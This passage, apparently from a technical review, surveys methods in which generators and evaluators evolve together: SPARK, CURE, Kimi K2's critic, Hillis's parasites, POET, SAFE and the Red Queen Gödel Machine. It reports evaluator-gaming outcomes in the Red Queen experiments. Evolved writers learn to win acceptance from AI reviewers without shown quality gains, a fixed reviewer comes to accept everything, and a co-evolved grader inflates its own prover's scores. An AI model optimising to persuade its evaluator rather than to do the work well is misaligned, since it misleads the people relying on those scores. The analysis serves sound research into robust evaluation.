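| SPARK, with repair exercises | 58.8% | 54.1% |

Training the model only to answer still produced two thirds of the improvement in judging. This resembles Yuan and colleagues' finding that judging can improve as a by-product. A text-only Qwen model of the same size didn't show this effect. Its judging score fell from 45.3% to 44.4% with answer training alone, but rose to 57.3% with SPARK.

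The gain in mathematics from learning to judge is smaller than it appears in the table, because SPARK also lets the model check and revise its answers during the test. When the other models could do the same, the one trained only to answer scored 56.6%, about two points below SPARK. The untrained model fell to 39.9% because it often misjudged its own work.

In SPARK, the program supplies every reward for answers, although Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more accurate judge gives the policy better training signals. Learning to judge can improve the answers only because the judge and the policy share weights. SPARK avoids alignment collapse because its criterion for a good answer never changes, so the feedback that causes collapse is absent.

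### CURE: a coder and a test writer

Something similar is true of CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). One model writes both programs and unit tests, which are small checks that a program gives the right output for a given input. Each training problem comes with some trusted tests. The reward for a program is the number of trusted tests it passes, and a program that passes all of them counts as correct.

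The test writer's reward for each test depends on which of the coder's programs pass it. If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass.

| Generated test | A | B | C | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the wrong output | fail | fail | pass | fail | −1 |
| Too easy | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
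| Covers a difficult case | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |

Rewarding tests simply for passing correct programs would have made the easy test as good as the difficult one.

The reward comes from an analysis of how well a set of tests can pick out correct programs. Let p be the chance that a generated test is right, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. The quantity to maximize is

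μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. For m tests, this chance is at least roughly 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). With p = 0.7, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, μ is 0.36, and the bound for 200 tests is about 96%. The bound is loose, and far fewer tests can be useful in practice. The analysis assumes that a correct program always fails a wrong test and that the outcomes are independent, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the coder and the test writer share.

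After training on 4,500 problems, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by 5.3% when they wrote one program per problem. It rose by 9.0% when they wrote 16 programs and 16 tests and submitted the program that passed the most tests. Wang and colleagues also used the trained test writer to reward a different model, and report gains competitive with those from trusted tests.

CURE needs no correct programs to learn from, but it needs the trusted tests. During training, the coder's mistakes shape the test writer, while the generated tests never affect the coder's reward. *RM -RF* (2026) summarizes another system, UTRL, in which each model trains against the other. The test writer learns to catch the coder's bugs, and the coder learns to pass the generated tests. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

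### A co-trained critic in Kimi K2

The Chinese AI company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from 2025, with a critic that also changed during training. Kimi's summary describes a "self-judging mechanism" for tasks such as writing research reports, where a program can't check quality. The model compares pairs of its own answers using written rubrics, and the results serve as its reward.

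Moonshot first trained the critic on a mix of public and private preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on the policy's latest attempts at problems with checkable answers. Unlike in SPARK, the critic's judgments also train the policy, so each can affect what the other learns. The checkable problems remain the anchor throughout the run.

That anchor covers subjects such as mathematics and code, while the critic's verdicts matter most in writing and conversation, so the arrangement depends on better judgment in one area carrying over to the other. SPARK provides some evidence that it does. Its judging exercises were all mathematical, yet its text-only model improved from 49.5% to 58.8% on RewardBench 2, which covers many subjects. The model that also reads images gained only 3.5 points. Moonshot credits its loop with improvements in creative writing and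 the understanding of users' intentions, but the finished model's scores also reflect the rest of its training, so we can't tell from them how much a changing critic contributed.

Several of the safeguards are rules that people wrote. An answer may not open with praise for the question or explain why the answer itself is good, and it is penalised if it exceeds a length limit. The rubrics also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot acknowledges that they may therefore favour confident answers to ambiguous questions. Training the critic further on marking mathematics is unlikely to correct this, because the critic would still be applying its rubric as written.

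## What did evolutionary computation already know about coevolving solutions and tests?

Evolutionary computation improves programs and designs by mutation and selection. By 1990, researchers in the field were also evolving the tests used to judge solutions. The best-known early experiment succeeded, but later work showed that such a system can lose its selection pressure or cycle without making progress, even while every score looks good.

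### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network for three numbers that compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again would fix this. The challenge is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the best human design needed 65 in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

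*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes breeding populations of 65,536 sorting networks on a parallel computer. Each genome encoded between 60 and 120 comparisons. The first 32 followed a pattern shared by most of the best known networks, and the rest started out random. The program scored each network by the share of sample inputs it sorted, discarded the worse half, and mated the survivors with neighbours on a grid. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

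Hillis found two reasons why populations of sorting networks stopped improving. The populations settled on a reasonably good network that could not improve without first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy, since after a few generations almost every surviving network sorted most of them correctly.

The remedy was a second population of "parasites" on the same grid, each consisting of 10 to 20 test inputs. A network's score depended on the tests at its location, and each parasite scored a point for every test the network there failed. The faulty three-number network sorts four of the six possible orders, so a random test exposes it only one time in three. Parasites containing (3, 2, 1) or (2, 3, 1) would multiply wherever that network was common, until networks with the extra comparison replaced it.

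The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, one more than the human record. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them did not tend to get stuck even after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computation, because a few well-chosen tests were enough.

Hillis reports the best network from each method but not how much results varied between runs. He also tried tests that changed over time or from place to place without evolving, but gives no results for them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from simply changing the tests rather than from evolving them.

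The parasites determined which lists the networks had to sort, but they could not affect the scoring, because whether a list is in order is a matter of fact. Hillis's criterion could therefore become badly targeted, but not lenient in the way a self-trained judge can. The finished network was also easy to check. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts any input, so 65,536 tests are enough to verify a network with 16 inputs.

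### Disengagement, cycling and overspecialization

Suppose agents of strength 3, 4 and 5 face tests of difficulty 10, 11 and 12, and an agent passes a test if its strength is at least the difficulty. Every agent scores zero and every test gets full marks, so selection can't favor any agent or test over another. A test of difficulty 5 would separate the strongest agent from the other two, but it would score less than the impossible tests and die out. This problem, called disengagement, is the same as that of a saturated benchmark, except that the tests can be too hard as well as too easy.

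Disengaged populations can also get worse. Cartlidge and Bullock showed this in *Learning lessons from the common cold* with strings of 100 binary digits, in a game where the player with more ones wins. To give the tests an advantage, they gave each one two strings and counted a position as a one if either string had a one there. A random agent therefore has about 50 ones and a random test about 75. In a typical run, both sides improved quickly at first. From about generation 75 to 450, the tests won every game, selection stopped, and mutation returned both populations to those random levels. When each test had three strings, the agents fell behind at once and never recovered.

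A different example illustrates cycling. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) reduced coevolution to three "number games" whose players are just numbers. In one of them, each player is a pair of numbers, and only the position where the two players' numbers are closest decides the winner. Three such players are A = (2, 9), B = (6, 8) and C = (3, 7).

- A beats B, because they are closest in the second number and 9 is more than 8.
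- B beats C, again on the second number, 8 to 7.
- C beats A, because they are closest in the first number and 3 is more than 2.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A search that starts with C and replaces its champion whenever a challenger wins will move to B, then to A, then back to C, even though each new champion beat the one before it. A fixed score can't produce this loop, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, list these rock-paper-scissors relations among the features that distinguish coevolution from ordinary evolution.

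Agents can overspecialize even when the rules contain no rock-paper-scissors loop. Suppose one agent has skill 5 in both arithmetic and geometry, and another has 7 in arithmetic and 1 in geometry. If all the current tests are arithmetic problems of difficulty 6, only the specialist passes, and its descendants take over. The tests then shift to geometry, where problems of difficulty 2 defeat every remaining agent, though the agent that died out would have passed them. The population relearns geometry and may lose its arithmetic skill. Watson and Pollack found that having several dimensions of skill was enough to cause oscillation and failure. In later experiments with number games, this sometimes did more harm than rock-paper-scissors relations. Pagie and Mitchell compared coevolution with ordinary evolution and also found evidence that high-quality strategies could become less general when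 the opposing population exploited weaknesses.

### Measuring progress against a moving opponent

Scores from inside the system can't reveal these failures. Suppose agents pass half their tests whenever their average strength equals the average difficulty.

| Agents' strength | Tests' difficulty | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| rises from 5 to 9 | rises from 5 to 9 | stays at 50% |
| falls from 5 to 2 | falls from 5 to 2 | stays at 50% |
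| falls from 5 to 4 | falls from 5 to 2 | rises |

When agents and tests evolve together, agents with a flat score may be improving rapidly or steadily getting worse, and a rising score may come from worse agents facing much worse tests. Biologists call rapid progress with a flat score the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed comparing generations at the end of a run by playing the best individual from each generation against the best opponents from every earlier one. If there has been lasting progress, later individuals beat old opponents as well as recent ones. In the sequence C, B, A, C above, this comparison reveals the cycle because the fourth champion beats the third but loses to the second.

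Beating every ancestor is still weaker evidence of general ability than it seems, because the lineage evolved by beating those opponents. It is like testing a model on its training data. An agent may beat all its ancestors and lose to an opponent from a separate run. For years, populations in competitive experiments usually cycled, repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Sorting networks avoid the difficulty of measuring general ability, since anyone can run a finished network on every possible input.

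### Old opponents, rare victories and milder tests

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew published several remedies in 1997 and tried them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The simplest is the hall of fame, which saves the best individual from each generation and tests new opponents against a sample of those saved as well as against the current population. In the overspecialization example, an old geometry test in the hall of fame would have counted against the specialist before the generalist died out.

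Their second remedy, competitive fitness sharing, divides one point per test equally among the agents that pass it, so a pass is worth less when many agents achieve it. Suppose three agents all pass tests 1 and 2, and a fourth passes only test 3. The fourth agent comes last by a simple count, with one pass against two. Under sharing, each of the first three earns 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 points and the fourth earns 1, so the only agent that can pass test 3 survives.

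A hall of fame makes progress steadier but can narrow it. In at least one experiment, individuals evolved with a hall of fame lost to those evolved without one. More recent systems still use similar methods. Zong and colleagues describe how AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained its main agents against their own past versions to prevent forgetting, and against "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses. The adversarial pool in the Red Queen Gödel Machine also resembles a hall of fame.

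Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) point out in *Caring versus Sharing* that neither method does much about disengagement. If no agent passes any test, there are no victories to share, and old tests help only if some are easy enough. Their remedy came from biology. Malaria can incapacitate its host and still spread, because mosquitoes carry it, but a common cold spreads by contact and does better if its host stays active. They therefore gave a test its highest score when agents won about a quarter of their games against it, and a lower score if they won more or fewer. With agents of strength 3, 4 and 5, one agent in three passes a test of difficulty 5, so that test now scores higher than a test of difficulty 10, which no agent can pass.

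In the game of counting ones, this rule kept the populations engaged in every run with three-string tests, and both sides reached higher levels than under the usual scoring. Cartlidge and Bullock then tried the rule on sorting networks for 13 numbers, with 30 runs for each condition and equal computing time. They measured the best network on all possible inputs, so the result didn't depend on the tests that had evolved. Milder tests gave clearly better networks when each population had 25 members, but the advantage shrank with populations of 50 and 100. That fits the explanation, because a larger population is less likely to contain only agents that lose to every test. Cartlidge and Bullock call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

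The rule is better at preventing disengagement than reversing it, because once every test defeats every agent, all the tests still get the same score. The target of a quarter is also arbitrary, and Cartlidge and Bullock suspected that it had kept agents from reaching perfect scores in the counting game. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) adjusts the target automatically as engagement changes, and reports better results than the fixed rule on sorting networks and mazes. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) propose a simpler technique, substitution of the fittest, which needs no calibration. In a minimal test problem, it maintained engagement better than existing techniques and was about as good at finding solutions.

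### Minimal criteria and POET

Minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2017, drops the ranking altogether. Mazes evolve together with the neural networks that navigate them. A navigator may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one navigator solves it. Mazes are not rewarded for being hard, but they can become harder as long as some navigator can still solve them. In their experiments, a single run produced many increasingly complex mazes along with navigators that could solve them.

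Under this rule, a maze that no navigator can solve leaves no descendants, so the mazes can't become too hard for the whole population of navigators. The search must start with some solvable mazes and some navigators that can solve them. It also puts little pressure on navigators to solve harder mazes, since they can all qualify on the same easy one. Brant and Stanley later limited how many navigators could qualify on any one maze.

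POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), from Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley in 2019, combines a minimal criterion with ordinary training. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its tests are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The loop has three parts:

1. Each course has its own walker, which trains to cross it.
2. From time to time, the system alters existing courses to make new ones. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
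3. The system tries walkers on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

The transfers can free a walker from a poor gait, because a gait learned on one course may work well on another. POET's walkers eventually crossed courses that the same training algorithm could not master from scratch. A curriculum that moved step by step from flat ground to the target course also failed on the hardest ones. The comparison favours POET somewhat, since the targets were courses that POET had generated and already solved. Still, it is good evidence that an indirect route through other tasks can succeed where steady progress towards the target fails.

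### Fitness predictors

In all these systems, the tests evolve but the scoring rule stays the same. Schmidt and Lipson (2008), in *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors*, came closer to evolving the scoring rule itself. Their main application was symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Testing every formula on all the data is slow, so they evolved faster substitutes for the full test, called fitness predictors. In this setting, a predictor is a small selection of data points, and a formula's estimated fitness is its error on those points.

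Suppose the search is comparing two formulas on the data y = x² for x from 0 to 4. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| Data used | Error of y = x | Error of y = 3x − 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All five points | 4 | 2 |
| Predictor P: x = 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictor Q: x = 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

Predictor P ranks the formulas in the wrong order, while predictor Q ranks them correctly with two fifths of the work. Q is also closer to the true errors, so the method keeps Q and discards P. It checks the predictors' accuracy by computing the exact fitness of a few "trainer" formulas, the ones the current predictors disagree about most. As the population of formulas changes, the trainers change too, and the search breeds new predictors suited to the formulas it now has to compare.

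This is the same arrangement as a reward model retrained on the policy's latest answers, but with the great advantage that the system can run the full evaluation to get exact fitness, so there is always a current standard for correcting the predictors. A predictor only needs to be accurate on the kinds of solution the search is producing. An earlier version, Schmidt and Lipson's *Co-evolution of Fitness Maximizers and Fitness Predictors*, selected predictors by how well they told good solutions from bad.

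The method scaled well on randomly generated problems as the target formulas became more complex. Schmidt and Lipson also report that it found solutions more reliably and reduced bloat, the tendency of evolved formulas to grow without improving. Drahošová (2017) used the same kind of predictor to speed up the automatic design of programs and digital circuits. These are mainly gains in efficiency, since the predictors approximate a criterion that people had already defined.

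### SAFE: evolving the objective function

Even when the goal is clear, the obvious way of scoring progress towards it can be misleading. A robot in a maze may be a few cells from the exit but blocked by a wall, so it must first move away to get out. If evolution rewards closeness to the exit, the robot stays stuck at the wall. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, tried to evolve a better objective function alongside the robots.

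Each robot is a list of 16 numbers between −1 and 1. The numbers are weights on eight sensors, four for the distance to the nearest obstacle and four for the direction of the exit, and they determine how the robot moves for 300 steps. Each objective function is a pair [a, b] of numbers between 0 and 1, and gives a robot the score

a × 1/(distance to the exit) + b × novelty,

where novelty is the average distance between the place the robot ends up and the 15 nearest endpoints of other robots, past and present. Every function scores every robot, and a robot's fitness is the highest score it receives.

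The objective functions are scored only on novelty, measured by how far [a, b] lies from other pairs, so their fitness doesn't depend on the robots. Sipper and colleagues call this commensalism, in which one species benefits and the other is unaffected. SAFE doesn't meet the definition of coevolution that Zong and colleagues use, which requires pressure in both directions.

SAFE solved mazes on which evolution by distance alone failed, and did as well as or slightly better than novelty search, which rewards only new endpoints. However, the evolving functions may have contributed little to these results. Neither weight can exceed 1, so no function can give a higher score than [1, 1]. For a robot 20 cells from the exit with a novelty of 8, the function [0.5, 0.5] gives 4.03 and [1, 1] gives 8.05. Once the population contains a function close to [1, 1], which selection for variety makes likely,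 that function determines nearly every robot's fitness. The system then behaves like a fixed rule that adds closeness to novelty. In this example novelty supplies 8 of the 8.05 points, which would also explain why SAFE performed similarly to novelty search. Sipper and colleagues compared SAFE with distance, novelty and random search, but not with the fixed sum.

Later the same year, Sipper and colleagues applied SAFE to four standard problems, each with two quantities to minimize, f₁ and f₂, to find the whole range of best compromises between them. SAFE rescales the weights a and b to add up to 1 and scores a solution as 1/(a f₁ + b f₂). On three problems, its average error was between 3 and 15 times smaller than the best figure in two recent papers, and on the fourth it was more than eight times larger. The comparison did not account for how much computation each method used.

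Taking the highest score causes a similar difficulty in this version. If f₁ is 0.2 and f₂ is 0.6, equal weights give a score of 2.5, while putting all the weight on f₁ gives 5. When both quantities are positive, putting all the weight on the smaller one always gives the highest score, so a varied population of functions again comes close to a fixed rule that scores each solution only on its smaller quantity.

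Sipper and colleagues chose novelty because they saw no clear way to measure the quality of an objective function, and they suggest that better measures may exist. Schmidt and Lipson could check a predictor against exact fitness on a few formulas. The corresponding check for the maze would be whether robots bred under a given objective function reach the exit, which requires a whole evolutionary run for each function.

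## How can an evolutionary search replace its evaluator while it runs?

Checking an evaluator takes much less work when people have already done the same job, as conference reviewers have with papers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues introduced in June 2026 and have since revised, uses records of such decisions to choose when a new reviewer should replace the current one. Most of its mechanisms come from three earlier searches that used fixed tests.

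### Searches with fixed tests

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove that an extra tool, for example, will make a coding agent better. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the proofs, and their Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then runs tests.

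In one variant of the search, the starting agent wrote every modification, instead of each agent rewriting itself, and the gains soon tapered off. In another, the search kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, and one bad modification made later progress harder. The improvements also held with a language model the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

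The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores of their own, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at rewriting itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks the correlation was only 0.29. They therefore rate an agent by its clade, the biologists' word for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

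clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A scores higher on its own tests, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) passes only 16 of 50, or 32%, while B's passes 28 of 50, or 56%, so the search is more likely to breed from B. In the same experiment, the clade score correlated at 0.78 with the descendants' best result, after the researchers removed the data that would have made the comparison circular. Those figures give more weight to agents that were tested more. With equal weights, the gap on SWE-bench narrows to 0.41 against 0.51, but the gap on Polyglot widens.

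The Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs one test at a time, so it can drop a weak agent early. It chooses agents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each agent from the range its results allow and picks the agent with the highest draw. This gives little-tested agents a chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

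In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure designed for coding determines what an agent should change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved that procedure into the code the agent can edit. Each of their programs contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta-agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. This allowed the search to work on tasks other than coding. On predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, the median accuracy of five runs rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a hand-built reviewer. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from correcting that. With the meta-agent frozen, the median stayed at zero. In these experiments, people still fixed the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

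### How one reviewer replaces another

The Red Queen Gödel Machine runs programs like those in *Hyperagents* under the Huxley search, and adds a way to change the evaluator. The same combination without that addition serves as its baseline. Each entry in the archive is a workspace with code for several roles, such as a writer and a reviewer, plus a meta-agent that can edit all of it. The search then works in epochs:

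1. It freezes a copy of the current reviewer, which grades every paper the writers produce until the next checkpoint.
2. The meta-agents keep editing their workspaces, so new reviewers appear along with new writers. The search tests these challengers on an anchor of papers with known human decisions.
3. At the checkpoint, the challenger with the best anchor score takes over if it beats the current reviewer. A tie leaves the current one in place.
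4. After a replacement, the search deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates the rankings. Results on the anchor don't depend on who was reviewing, so they stay. Iacob and colleagues call this selective erasure.

The anchor score has to allow for luck, because some challengers have judged only a few papers. For a reviewer with S right verdicts and F wrong ones, it is the best-belief score

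BB_ε = I_ε⁻¹(1 + S, 1 + F),

where I⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularised incomplete beta function. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after these verdicts the true accuracy exceeds BB_ε with probability 1 − ε. The search uses ε = 0.05. The counts below are invented.

| Reviewer | Right on the anchor | Accuracy | Best-belief score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.69 |
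| Challenger X | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Challenger Y | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.80 |

Y replaces the old reviewer. X has been just as accurate so far, but it has judged only ten papers, too few for it to be chosen over Y, which has a longer record. Now suppose two writers have each submitted 20 papers to the old reviewer and 20 to Y.

| Writer | Old reviewer accepts | Y accepts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
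| A | 18 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| B | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

If the search kept the old scores, A would still lead and Y's scores would have little effect. Once the old scores are erased, B leads. In a control run without erasure, the rankings before and after a reviewer was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, while in the ordinary runs the order changed permanently. The strongest lineage usually survived the change, so replacing the reviewer didn't restart the search from scratch.

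The replacement rule is looser than its description. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, say that a challenger wins only when they are "fairly sure it is statistically better". But the rule compares cautious estimates of the two reviewers' accuracy, and doesn't test whether the difference between them is real. If the current reviewer judged 40 of 50 papers correctly, a challenger with 41 of 50 would score 0.71 and replace it. A challenger with 80 of 100 would score 0.73 and also replace it, although the two are equally accurate.

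Replacing the evaluator takes a lot of computation because the search has to grade old work again. Checkpoints therefore come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the search would have to reprocess at most about 16,000 old records across all checkpoints. With a checkpoint after every evaluation, it could have to reprocess as many as 75 million.

The criterion is fixed within an epoch, so the theory behind the Huxley search applies there, provided the language model's supplier doesn't change the model midway. Iacob and colleagues say the guarantee stops at the checkpoint. The theory doesn't ensure that the last epoch's writers are better than the first's by any common standard. The same structure also allows other changes at a checkpoint, such as harder tasks, which the researchers tried in an experiment on rewards for a simulated robot.

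### Two coding tasks out of 28

Tests already provide a good criterion for coding, but an agent needs many steps to complete a coding task. A simple reviewer can judge code in one query, so Iacob and colleagues added one in addition to the tests. The resulting coder beat the baseline's coder on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Solved with an evolving reviewer | Solved by the baseline |
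|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 28 | 23 (82.1%) | 21 (75.0%) |
| Polyglot | 166 | 119 (71.7%) | 116 (69.9%) |

The gaps were two and three tasks. Each method ran only once per benchmark, so the variation between runs is unknown, and gaps this small could easily be luck. The DeepSWE figures are for GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort. At high effort, the evolved coder solved 24 tasks and the baseline's coder solved 23, while GPT-6 Astra in a plain, unevolved harness averaged just over 23.

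The evidence on token use is also mixed. On Polyglot, the new search needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to surpass the baseline's results. On DeepSWE, it used 587 million tokens before producing its best coder, while the baseline used 429 million.

### Did the reviewer cause the gain?

A reviewer can steer the search only if its verdicts separate good patches from bad ones, and on DeepSWE they mostly didn't. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three of those replacements came before the winning coder appeared. Those three reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged and about 95% of the passing ones. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of failing patches. Iacob and colleagues conclude that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal.

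Unlike its predecessors, the last reviewer applied each patch to a scratch copy of the repository before deciding. It accepted only 20.8% of the failing patches, but it also rejected about two thirds of the passing ones. On patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passing and on failing patches) was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for its predecessors and 0.5 for guessing. This shows that a reviewer with a better anchor score can also be better at judging the patches a search produces. But the last reviewer does not explain the search's result, because all its work came after the winning coder had appeared. The search used about four fifths of its tokens after that point without producing a better coder.

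So the claim that a better judge selected a better coder has little support on DeepSWE. The reviewer may have helped in another way, because coder and reviewer share a workspace. Of the patches that changed code, 83% altered something both roles use or altered both roles at once. The first patch in the winning line gave the reviewer a separate research step and the coder a checklist of the behaviour a task requires. Perhaps having to write instructions for judging patches helps the meta-agent write better instructions for producing them. A run with a reviewer whose verdicts didn't count would test this, and a run with a frozen reviewer would show whether replacing the reviewer matters. Iacob and colleagues ran controls for papers and proofs but not for code.

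The anchor also limited what the DeepSWE reviewer could add. It consisted of pairs of patches, one that had passed the benchmark's tests and one that had failed them. A reviewer could therefore match the anchor perfectly by predicting the results of tests that the search runs anyway, without learning about qualities that tests miss, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

The Polyglot reviewers had a richer anchor, made of human verdicts on real code changes. Their rules grew more forgiving, although Iacob says in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), that "the bar keeps rising" as the agent improves. The first replacement could fail a patch only for a concrete defect and had instructions to "prefer pass" when the evidence was balanced. The last could fail a patch only for a defect visible in the changed lines. The anchor rewards agreement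 with people, so if the current reviewer is too strict, its replacement has to be more lenient to agree with them more often.

### Papers that convince AI reviewers

There are no tests for paper writing. The writer drafts a paper from the title and abstract of a real one, and the current reviewer accepts or rejects it. After the search, Iacob and colleagues had each selected writer produce 100 papers and submitted them to four AI reviewers: a fixed prompt from the company Sakana AI, a reviewer published with *Hyperagents*, the baseline's reviewer and the new search's reviewer.

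| Papers accepted out of 100 | Sakana AI | *Hyperagents* | Baseline's | New search's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline writer | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8% |
| New search, at similar cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8% |
| New search, best writer | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5% |

The effect is much larger than in coding. Reviewers accepted papers by the new search's best writer in 162 of 400 verdicts, and papers by the baseline writer in 87. Bias in the new search's reviewer doesn't explain the gap, because without that reviewer the counts are still 131 and 77 out of 300. Even the baseline's reviewer accepted more papers from the new search's writer than from the writer that evolved alongside it. Most of the advantage was already there when the two searches had used a similar number of tokens, and using five times as many added only seven acceptances.

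The same 100 papers won 5 acceptances from one reviewer and 86 from another, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. All four reviewers and the writers ran on GPT-5.5, so the panel is less varied than it looks. No human expert read the papers. The evolved writers are clearly better at convincing GPT-5.5 under several sets of instructions, but it is unclear whether they write better papers.

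### Proofs, with and without the home grader

In the proof experiment, a prover writes solutions to Olympiad problems and a grader marks them out of seven. The final test used 20 held-out problems, and three graders marked each proof. The comparison included a pipeline built by hand for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached the gold-medal standard.

| Prover | Mean score | Mean without the new search's grader | Full marks |
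|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built pipeline | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Baseline | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| New search, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The best prover leads only because of the scores from the grader that evolved alongside it. That grader's average score for the prover works out to about 4.9, while the other two graders averaged 4.03. It gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the others gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three graders gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built pipeline's proofs.

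The home grader could still be right. It was the most accurate of the graders tested on 100 held-out proofs with human grades, and a later edit taught it to credit correct proofs that were terse or differed from the reference solution. Only human grades for the new proofs could show whether it recognised good work or missed the same errors as its prover. Without its vote, the prover is level with the hand-built pipeline and 0.43 points ahead of the baseline. That lead is also inconclusive, with 20 problems and standard errors of about 0.4. An earlier prover from the same search tied with the baseline at 3.73, and finding the best prover took four times as many tokens as finding the baseline's.

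### A reviewer that accepted everything

Iacob and colleagues repeated the paper experiment with a different model, Nemotron 3 Super, and switched off parts of the method. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Run | Writer's papers accepted by the run's own reviewer | Reviewer right on the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviewer | 100.0% | 78.2% ± 4.4 |
| Replacement, no adversarial pool | 89.5% | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
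| Replacement and pool, no erasure | 90.0% | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Full method | 90.1% | 95.0% ± 10.3 |

By the end, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It judged nearly four in five human papers correctly, but it could no longer distinguish between this writer's papers. This is the study's best evidence that an evaluator can be adequate at the start of a search and inadequate by the end. Nobody measured the papers' quality independently, so it's unclear whether they had become good or the writer had only learned to get them accepted.

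Replacement left some room for improvement, but not much, because those reviewers still accepted about 90% of what their own writers produced. Their higher accuracy on the anchor should also be discounted somewhat, because the search picked them for doing well on that very set, and the width of the intervals suggests that the full method's 95% rests on only about 20 verdicts. The table shows no measurable benefit from erasure. The rankings showed that erasure changes which agents the search favours, but these runs don't establish that those agents are better.

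The proof experiment had similar controls, run with Nemotron 3 Ultra. The full method's prover averaged 3.60 out of 7, compared with 3.14 without the adversarial pool and 2.64 without replacement. Its grader matched human grades on 67.3% of 548 proofs, compared with 56.0% without replacement. The theory predicts this order, but all the intervals overlap widely. In a separate control, the prover and grader both evolved while the evaluator that guided the search stayed fixed. That grader reached 65.7% agreement with human grades, almost as high as the full method's. Two runs without replacement thus differed by nearly ten percentage points, so much of the difference between conditions may be variation between runs.

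### When AI reviewers favour AI papers

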